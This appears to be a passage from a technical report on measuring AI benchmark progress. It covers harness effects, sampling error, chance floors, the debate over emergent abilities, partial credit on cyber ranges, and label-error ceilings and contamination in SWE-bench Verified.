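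Back-filling is not always possible, because companies withdraw old models. *Think Fast* substitutes davinci-002 for GPT-3 and plots it at GPT-3's date. Other models were never available to outsiders, so Epoch AI has no results of its own for Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher. Even when an old model can be run, it may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill under test, such as not following the answer format. Pimpale and colleagues gave models without built-in tool calling a worked example of how to use the tools, which is a sensible precaution when running a 2023 model on a 2025 benchmark.

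### One harness or the best available

The harness, which many papers call the scaffold, can matter as much as the model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness of their own, while the best public system known to use that model scored 62.2%. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run at Princeton, lists the October 2024 version of the model at 38.0%. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and a position paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), collect examples of similar gaps.

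| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% (simple harness) | 62.2% (best public harness) | Pimpale and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |

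Pimpale and colleagues note that top systems often use more computation on each task and include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding the bug and for writing a test. The best public harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably had advantages like these.

ARC-AGI-3 has the largest gap. Its games come without instructions, and the score compares how many actions a system and humans need. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model two scores on the same private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The 99.9% came from a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Even with reasoning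 effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had described the mechanism a few weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with its finding.

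A newer study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), suggests that harness effects are often small, despite the large differences in these results. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier work, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On SWE-bench Verified, no harness was consistently best. Where there were enough tasks to put an upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Some differences were larger. The OpenCode harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another, although the 14-point lead was measured only on the 45 hardest tasks.

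The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because Liu and Han compared mature harnesses on recent models, whereas the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is between a deliberately plain harness and a tuned one. Epoch AI found differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, and says the harness matters most for weaker models. The effect also seems to be large when a harness doesn't give the model something it needs, such as its memory.

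The choice of harness affects the shape of the curve. Near the floor, models score low with every harness. In the middle, a good harness can add tens of points. Near the top, the gap closes. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Scores therefore rise earlier with the best available harness than with a minimal one. According to the survey, mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, so it passed 62% between the two releases. The best public harness had already reached 62% with a 2024 model.

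A history in one fixed harness is better for comparing models, while the best available results better track what people could do at a given date. Pimpale and colleagues keep one series with only their own harness and another that adds public leaderboard results, where they acknowledge that the harness differs at almost every point. Even a fixed harness can favour some models over others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models across different harnesses. On a scale where 1 would mean full agreement, the similarity was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The choice of harness may therefore decide which model holds the record on some benchmarks.

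### When a change in the test looks like progress

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Much of the coverage of Astra compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, and TNW later admitted that its own launch report had done the same. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from the change of harness. The error is proportionally larger on the logit scale, where the gain is 3.0 in the like-for-like comparison and 9.4 in the mixed one.

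Scores can also jump because an evaluator improves its own set-up. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, software environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs, and scores improved "significantly". It gave the benchmark a new version number, re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default. If it had continued the old series, the first models tested after the upgrade would have appeared to make a leap. The drawback is that any old model it did not re-run disappears from the default chart, which may remove the early, low-scoring part of the curve.

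Scoring rules can change too. Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on one of its coding benchmarks with a panel of two, which lowered scores by around 4% on average. If nobody re-scored the old results, a stricter rule would appear on the frontier as a plateau that lasts until new models make up the difference, and a more lenient rule would appear as a jump.

The treatment of missing answers can matter even more. At high reasoning effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowers the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back first were more often right, so the 37 were not a fair sample. Dropping a few faulty items matters less. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which could shift a score by at most 3.2 points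 and probably shifts it by about a tenth of a point. When a benchmark's owners correct many items at once, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath in June 2026, the old and new versions need separate histories.

### Sampling error

Even with everything held fixed, a score is only an estimate. The items are a sample of the questions that the authors could have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model would solve a share $p$ of all such questions and the benchmark has $n$ of them, the standard error of its score is

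$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GPQA Diamond has 198 items. At 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/198} = 0.036$, or 3.6 percentage points. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems in its current version, which gives $\sqrt{0.25/43} = 0.076$, or 7.6 points. A 95% interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so a score of 50% means roughly 43% to 57% on the first benchmark and 35% to 65% on the second. (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that two of the 43 problems are public and that its scores normally use the other 41, which makes the error slightly larger.)

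The standard error is smaller for scores near 0% or 100%. At a score of 90%, it is 2.1 points on a benchmark with 198 items and 4.6 points on one with 43. Repeating the test reduces the error only partly, because it averages out the variation in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of items. For GPT-5's 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points, and Epoch AI reports 2.2 from its repeated runs.

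If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. On GPQA Diamond, this is 5.0 points when both models score about 50%, which is more than the two points between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o in Epoch AI's history. But both models answer the same questions, so an easy sample raises both scores. Counting the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong therefore gives a better estimate. If two models with similar scores differ in this way on 40 of the 198 items, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{40}/198$, or 3.2 points.

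Many charts make single agent runs look less noisy than they are. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points. They calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used just 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score fell from 67% to 40% when the harness changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87% when it was rerun in the same harness.

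Noise also biases the running maximum upwards, because the record tends to go to a model that was both good and lucky. Suppose five models would each solve half of all possible questions. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high, which means a score of 54% on a 198-item benchmark and 59% on a 43-item one. The true bias is smaller because the models answer the same items, but it grows with the number of models competing. A lucky record stays on the chart until another model beats it, which makes the jump slightly too big and the plateau after it slightly too long.

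### A checklist for a usable history

- Record the exact version of each model and its public release date, and mark unreleased models.
- Note who ran the test, in which harness, at what reasoning effort and, if possible, at what cost. Save a copy of the source.
- Draw separate lines for one fixed harness and for the best available.
- Start a new series when the items, harness or scoring rule changes, and re-run at least a few old models to link it to the previous one.
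- Look for models older than the benchmark, and label any substitutes.
- Keep all the scores, compute the running maximum from them, and fit only the points that set a record.
- Give the number of items, the treatment of missing answers and a standard error for every score.

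## Correcting for chance and detecting progress near the floor

A model that scores 30% on a benchmark has solved nearly a third of the problems if it had to write out numerical answers, but it may have solved almost none if it had to choose among four options. Fitting a curve to a score history therefore requires an estimate of the floor, the score expected from guessing. Close to the floor, the percentage of items correct can also fail to reflect real progress, and other measures work better.

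### Where floors come from

The most familiar source of a floor is guessing among listed options. With $n$ options, the floor is $1/n$ if each is correct equally often. But on a yes/no test where 60% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 60%.

Short answers can also be guessed, although the effect is usually small. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. A guesser who knew which numbers come up most often would do slightly better.

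The third source is a default output that happens to pass the test. Suppose a benchmark asks for 100 programs that check files for errors, and for 12 of them the tests contain only error-free files. A program that always prints "no errors" passes those 12, so the floor is 12%. No formula gives this number, so it has to be measured by submitting the trivial program, or an agent that does nothing, and recording the score.

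### The correction

The usual correction for guessing is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

It comes from a simple picture of the test-taker. If a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is $K + (1-K) \times \text{chance}$, and solving for $K$ gives the formula. On a four-option test:

- 30% becomes 5/75, or 6.7%.
- 44% becomes 19/75, or 25.3%.
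- 90% becomes 65/75, or 86.7%.

The correction subtracts 23 points at the low end and only 3 at the high end. GPT-4 Turbo's score on GPQA Diamond falls from 42% to 23%.

Models often have partial knowledge, which the formula doesn't account for. A model that could only rule out two wrong options on every four-option item would score 50% on average. Its corrected score would be 33%, although it knows none of the answers. The corrected score is best treated as a rescaling that puts guessing at zero, not as a measure of how many answers the model knows.

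Dividing by 0.75 in the rescaling also makes the standard error a third larger. With GPQA Diamond's 198 items, a raw score of 30% has a standard error of 3.3 points. The corrected score is 6.7% with a standard error of 4.3 points, so it is not clearly above zero. A model would need a raw score of about 31% to be two standard errors above chance. The ceiling needs rescaling as well. If faulty items limit the raw score to 95%, the corrected score can't pass 93%.

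### Fitting a curve without a floor

Leaving the floor out of a fit distorts the midpoint and the slope as well as the bottom of the curve. The table illustrates this with the example curve for GPQA Diamond from the first section (floor 25%, ceiling 95%, midpoint 1 July 2024, rate 2 per year). It lists the curve's values without noise, and their logits under two assumptions about the floor.

| Date | Score | Logit with floor at 25% | Logit with floor at 0% |
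|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2022 | 26.3% | −4.00 | −0.96 |
| Jul 2023 | 33.3% | −2.00 | −0.61 |
| Jul 2024 | 60.0% | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Jul 2025 | 86.7% | 2.00 | 2.34 |

With the correct floor, the logits rise by 2 every year. With the floor at zero, they rise by 0.35, then 1.15, then 1.80, so someone looking at the last column would wrongly conclude that progress was speeding up.

A straight line through the last three points of that column has a slope of 1.48 instead of 2 and crosses zero about six months too early. Part of the shift is error. The rest comes from the definition of the midpoint, since halfway between 0% and 95% is 47.5% rather than 60%, and the true curve passes 47.5% in February 2024. The fitted curve also gives a score of 9% for July 2022, far below what guessing would achieve. Including the July 2022 point in the fit lowers the slope further, to 1.11, and puts the midpoint more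 than nine months too early. Leaving out the floor therefore distorts the fit more when the history includes more of the slow start.

A floor set too high causes a different problem. A score below the assumed floor has no logit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Noise alone will push some weak models to 23% or 24% on a four-option test, where guessing averages 25%. Dropping those models would bias the fit upwards, so it is better to fit the raw scores with the floor in the formula.

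METR did this in its 2025 comparison of domains, which estimated time horizons from published benchmark scores. Its model has a chance parameter $c$ for each task, equal to 0 for free-response questions, $1/n$ for questions with $n$ options and 1/1000 for the AIME. The standard form of such a model is

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right),$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon, $t$ the time a human needs for the task and $\beta$ the slope. When a benchmark published only an overall score, METR set $\beta$ to 0.6 and searched for the horizon that reproduced the score.

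The following figures apply this method to an imaginary four-option test on which every question takes an expert one hour.

| Score | Horizon without the chance parameter | Horizon with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 44% | 45 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 12.7 hours | 8.7 hours |

Without the parameter, a model that guessed every answer would get a horizon of 17 minutes. Growth would also look slower than it was, because going from 30% to 90% takes about five doublings of the horizon without the parameter and seven and a half with it.

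### Scores below chance

Models score well below the nominal floor on some benchmarks, usually because of how the items were chosen. HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, and Humanity's Last Exam both filtered their questions against the best language models of the time.

The effect of this filtering on the floor depends on why the models failed. Suppose 450 four-option items remain after a filter removes everything one model got right. If the model was guessing on all 450, it would score about 25% on a second run, since its bad luck would not repeat. But if 200 of the items contain a wrong option that the model always chooses, it would get none of those right and about a quarter of the other 250, for a score of 14%, or −15% after correcting for chance. Other models with similar training will probably choose many of the same wrong options.

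A rise from 14% to 25% on such a test is therefore real progress, even though the chance-corrected score stays at or below zero. The progress may be narrow, since a later model can achieve it just by avoiding one earlier model's mistakes. For these benchmarks, the scores of models from the time of the filtering are a better guide to the floor than $1/n$.

A model can also score below chance because it refuses some questions or gives answers in a format the scoring program can't read. It then loses the points it would have gained by guessing. Counting missing answers separately from wrong ones shows whether this has happened.

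### Why progress can be invisible

Tests with a floor near zero need no correction for chance, but a model can improve a great deal on them without any change in its score.

Sampling noise is one reason. A model that would solve one in a thousand of the questions that might have been on a benchmark has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-item version. A successor that would solve one in a hundred still has a 37% chance, so a tenfold improvement could easily leave both at 0%. The standard-error formula from the last section wrongly gives an error of zero for a score of zero. A more useful rule is that after $n$ failures and no successes, success rates up to about $3/n$ remain plausible. For a model that solves none of the 43 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, that means rates up to about 7%. Years of scores near zero, like those on ARC-AGI-1, are therefore weak evidence that models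 were not improving.

All-or-nothing scoring is the other reason, and it matters most for tasks with many steps. If a task has $L$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of full success is $p^L$.

| Success per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 60% | 0.6% | below 0.001% |
| 70% | 2.8% | below 0.001% |
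| 80% | 10.7% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |

As per-step success rises from 50% to 90%, full success on the ten-step task rises from 0.1% to 35%. The first ten points of that improvement add half a point to the score, and the last ten add 24. On the fifty-step task, the same improvement barely changes the score, and almost all of the rise comes after per-step success passes 90%.

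This also produces S-curves, but asymmetric ones. If per-step success follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, the success rate on a whole ten-step task rises fastest at 39%, not 50%. As the number of steps grows, that point moves towards 37%, as in a Gompertz curve. Scores on a long all-or-nothing task therefore take off rather abruptly and level off more slowly, even when each step improves symmetrically.

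The formula assumes that steps are equally hard, that they fail independently and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Real tasks break all three assumptions. If failures cluster, so that a model gets every step right on half the tasks and every step wrong on the other half, per-step success and full-task success are both 50%. An agent that notices its errors and tries again will also do better than $p^L$.

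### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to an argument about whether larger language models acquire new abilities suddenly. Researchers plotted scores against model size rather than date, but the question was still whether a flat stretch followed by a steep rise came from the models or from the scoring.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Charts of emergent abilities typically showed several models near the floor and then one or two far above it.

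Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. They assumed that the chance $p$ of getting a single token (a word fragment or a digit or two) right rises smoothly with model size. If a metric requires $L$ correct tokens in a row, the score is roughly $p^L$, which appears to jump when $L$ is large and the chart includes only a few model sizes.

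They tested this on four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, the models seemed to gain the ability abruptly on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs with partial credit, counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

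A second test kept the all-or-nothing metric but used more problems. Even the smallest model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts. The apparent zeros had come from test sets too small to show rare successes.

The wider evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. In a hand-made list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. One gave credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the right option was the model's first choice. When the researchers replaced the second metric with the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared. With two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer. If that probability rises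 from 0.30 to 0.49, the first-choice metric stays at zero, while the Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.26.

They also produced jumps on purpose in small image classifiers. The classifiers improved smoothly with size when scored on single images, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every published jump. The paper concludes that some previously claimed emergent abilities are probably artefacts and that others might be real.

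Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work doesn't fully dispel the notion of emergence. A literature survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. In one kind that remains, the results of models trained the same way from different random starting points can fall into two separate groups instead of spreading around an average. Partial credit wouldn't obviously remove this split, because it is a difference between models rather than in how one model is scored.

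People also disagree about which metric should count. Someone who needs correct sums has good reason to prefer the all-or-nothing score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. On that view, the jump is real in the only sense that matters to the user, and the smooth curve is useful mainly as a warning that the jump is coming. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want. Their result suggests that a flat line at the floor of an all-or-nothing benchmark is weak evidence about whether the underlying skill is improving.

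### The probability of the right answer

If the score doesn't show progress, the probability that a model assigns to the right answer can show some of it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined how much of the signal remains after each stage of scoring a multiple-choice question. They tested five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks.

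Scoring starts with the probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. It then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, it gives one point if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

For every item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the result at each stage and the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. After the rescaling, only about 40% did, and the last stage lowered the figure further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

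Predictability is lost because the score also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model distributes probability among the wrong options, which varies widely between models and items. These variations don't average out, because a shift from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them rivals the right answer in probability.

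This qualifies the 2023 result, in which the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and in the 2024 experiments it did little to restore the link with computing power, so a metric can be smooth without being predictable. The probability before any rescaling is the best early sign of progress, but a steady rise in it isn't enough to predict when the benchmark score will leave the floor.

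It also has practical limits. Outsiders often can't obtain these probabilities for the leading commercial models. And when a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its final answer depends mostly on that reasoning.

### Repeated attempts

Anyone who can run a model can measure a very low success rate by running it many times. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 1,000 will produce about ten successes in 10,000 attempts, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of two. A later model with 50 successes in 10,000 attempts would be a clear improvement, even though a single pass over 100 items would probably show 0% for both.

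With repeated attempts at the same items, all ten successes could come from one unusually easy item. Testing on new items, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated for their arithmetic tasks, shows whether the ability extends beyond that item.

The average success rate is a better measure of progress than the share of items solved at least once, because pure guessing on a four-option test solves 94% of the items at least once in ten attempts.

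### Partial credit on a 32-step task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently measured progress that pass/fail scoring would have missed. It used "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated company network, that tests how far a model can carry an attack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

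AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, the first model to finish any. In AISI's later *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then made no further progress, getting about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. Successive Anthropic models therefore averaged roughly 11, 16 and 22 steps, but only the last completed any runs.

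The step count is also less noisy than the completion rate. A model that finishes 20% of its runs still has an 11% chance of failing ten in a row, so completions alone barely separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. They also barely separate the models in AISI's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. The 95% intervals for those completion rates overlap, at about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65% respectively.

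The average number of steps completed is not enough to determine the completion rate. If every step had the same chance of success and a model stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of 95.3% per step and a completion rate of 22%. An average of 22 steps would imply 97.6% and 46%. The observed completion rates, 0% and 30%, were both lower. This would be expected if the later steps are harder, but ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck.

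One weakness of counting steps is that an easy step gets the same weight as one that stops most models. The average also depends on how much computation each run may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. As AISI points out, the count also doesn't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for one particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

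Partial credit adds less when models either finish a task or fail early. *RangeFactory* (2026) scored the same runs by full completion and by partial progress on 1,148 simulated ranges. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 23.5% of the ranges and averaged 32.9% progress along the chains. If a finished run counts as 100%, the failed runs averaged only about 12%. On AISI's range, by contrast, Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 of the 32 steps.

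Without partial credit, scores on a benchmark can jump straight from floor to ceiling. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, on a harder range, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also mentions a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which may have made the task easier. A chart of these pass/fail results would jump from 0% to 100% whether GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped at the first obstacle or just short of the end.

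## Estimating the ceiling that label errors impose

Faulty items lower the ceiling of a score curve. People usually estimate the ceiling by subtracting the share of faulty items from 100%, which is correct only if no model ever passes a faulty item. For two widely used coding benchmarks, this method gives ceilings of about 84% and 70%, but models have scored well above both.

### What can be wrong with an item

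A wrong answer key marks the true answer as a mistake. On a four-option test, this hurts strong models more than weak ones, because a model that guesses still picks the option the key lists a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the answer never does. When a question is ambiguous and the key accepts only one of several reasonable readings, a good model scores correctly about as often as it chooses the intended reading.

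Coding benchmarks have their own faults because their tasks usually come from the history of real projects, whose developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task asks for a tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so many valid solutions fail with an import error, as OpenAI notes. Either adding the name to the description or loosening the test would solve the problem, so it could count as missing information or as a test that rejects valid solutions. Auditors classify such faults differently, which makes their counts by type hard to compare.

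Tests can also accept bad solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, but the tests cover only the error handling, so a cache that never stores anything passes. Such faults raise scores, including those of weak models.

### From faults to a ceiling

Suppose a share $e$ of the items is faulty. A model solves a share $p$ of the sound items and passes a share $q$ of the faulty ones, so its score is

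$$S = (1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

A perfect model has $p = 1$, which gives the ceiling

$$L = 1 - e(1-q).$$

This equals $1-e$ only if $q$ is zero. Take a benchmark of 100 items, 15 of them faulty. Six have a wrong answer key, and a perfect model fails them all. Four are ambiguous, and the model passes half of them. Five have tests so weak that any attempt passes. The ceiling is 85 + 2 + 5 = 92%, whereas subtracting the faulty share gives 85%.

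The term $e(1-q)$ is the share of items that are faulty and that the model fails. Faulty items that the model passes don't lower its ceiling, but they make its score a worse measure of skill.

The formula also works backwards. Since $p$ can't exceed 1,

$$q \ge \frac{S - (1-e)}{e}.$$

A score above $1-e$ therefore means that the model passed some faulty items, or that the auditors condemned some sound ones.

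If $q$ stays at zero, the score over time is the curve for the sound items multiplied by $1-e$, with the same midpoint and rate. But $q$ can change from model to model. If later models pass mislabeled items that earlier ones failed, the ceiling rises, and the score can climb again after it seemed to have leveled off for good.

### How auditors find faults

The cleanest method is to have several experts independently check each item in a random sample. This is expensive because measuring an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 items, nearly all of which have no errors. Auditors therefore tend to start with the items that models fail, where errors are more common.

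How much they concentrate depends on the model. The table assumes that 5% of items are faulty and that no model passes them.

| Success on sound items | Share of the model's failures that are faulty items |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

The benchmark is the same in every row. If an auditor finds that most of the items a strong model fails are faulty, the auditor has learned that the model is strong but little about the other items. Applying the rate of faulty items among the failures to the whole benchmark would greatly overstate the number of errors.

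Counting only the faults found among failures has the opposite bias, because it leaves out faulty items that models pass. Say a model passes 80 of 100 items, and auditors find that ten of the 20 it fails are faulty. Removing failed items can never lower a score, and removing these ten raises it to 80/90, or 89%. If 16 of the model's passes depended on weak tests, auditors who checked every item would remove those too, and the score would be 64/74, or 86%.

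Auditors also make mistakes, though how often is rarely measured. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark for less common programming languages, reports that on 65 tasks people had also judged, automated screening caught 49 of the 51 problematic tasks but cleared only 7 of the 14 acceptable ones. The human judges also had low initial agreement. Even a much lower false-alarm rate matters when most items are sound. If auditors catch nearly every faulty item but also flag 15% of the sound ones, a benchmark with a true fault rate of 15% will appear to have a fault rate of about 27%.

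Language models now do much of this work. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13% for mathematics, 14% for coding and above 40% for medicine and safety.

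The researchers checked the auditor's findings against repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had made independently. In this test the auditor also had access to recordings of agents attempting the tasks. It found 14 of 21 known faults. Of its 24 findings on those tasks, 58% matched a known fault, and some of the others may have been real faults the maintainers had missed. A figure like 25.7% is therefore only a rough estimate of how common faults are, which makes it a poor basis for calculating a precise ceiling.

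### SWE-bench Verified: two audits

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task. It kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested.

In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated how many faulty tasks had survived. None of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved 85 of the tasks. Brand and Denain checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, a rate of 35%. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the five had solved, the figure would be 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%. They describe their criteria as strict. For example, they counted as invalid a task that mentions a failure with negative hours but whose tests also check negative minutes.

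OpenAI's audit of February 2026 used a larger set of difficult tasks. It covered 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every reported fault. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a specific implementation.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. One came from a patch that fixed three separate bugs, of which the description covered one.
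- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

Eighty-two faulty tasks are 16.4% of 500, so $1-e$ is 83.6%. This excludes any faults in the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

OpenAI found more faults than Brand and Denain partly because it examined more tasks. If 35% of its 138 tasks had been faulty, the total would have been 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which is the top of the earlier range. The rest of the gap comes from the higher fault rate among the tasks OpenAI examined. Chance could explain some of that difference, since Brand and Denain's 14 faulty tasks out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 50%, but OpenAI's 59% is outside that range. The two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of what a solver can reasonably infer.

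A check by METR points to fewer faults. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. The maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one task. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's result, because METR's sample included failures by much weaker models on tasks that were too hard for them.

METR's main result concerns the opposite fault, tests that pass bad patches. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told which patches were human. The maintainers were inconsistent and would have merged only 68% of the original human fixes. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Many were rejected for poor style, which a functional test isn't meant to catch. Others didn't fix the bug or broke something else.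 The tests should have caught these, and missing them inflates scores below the ceiling without changing the ceiling itself.

### The plateau, the evidence of contamination and the retirement

In the six months before OpenAI published its audit, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. With a ceiling at 83.6%, this slow rise looked like the end of the curve, since 80.9% is 97% of the way to that ceiling, a logit of 3.4. With a ceiling at 100%, the same score has a logit of 1.4, and about a fifth of the range remains.

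OpenAI also distrusted the scores because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of Django, the project the task involved. The model seems to have recalled the parameter from public release notes.

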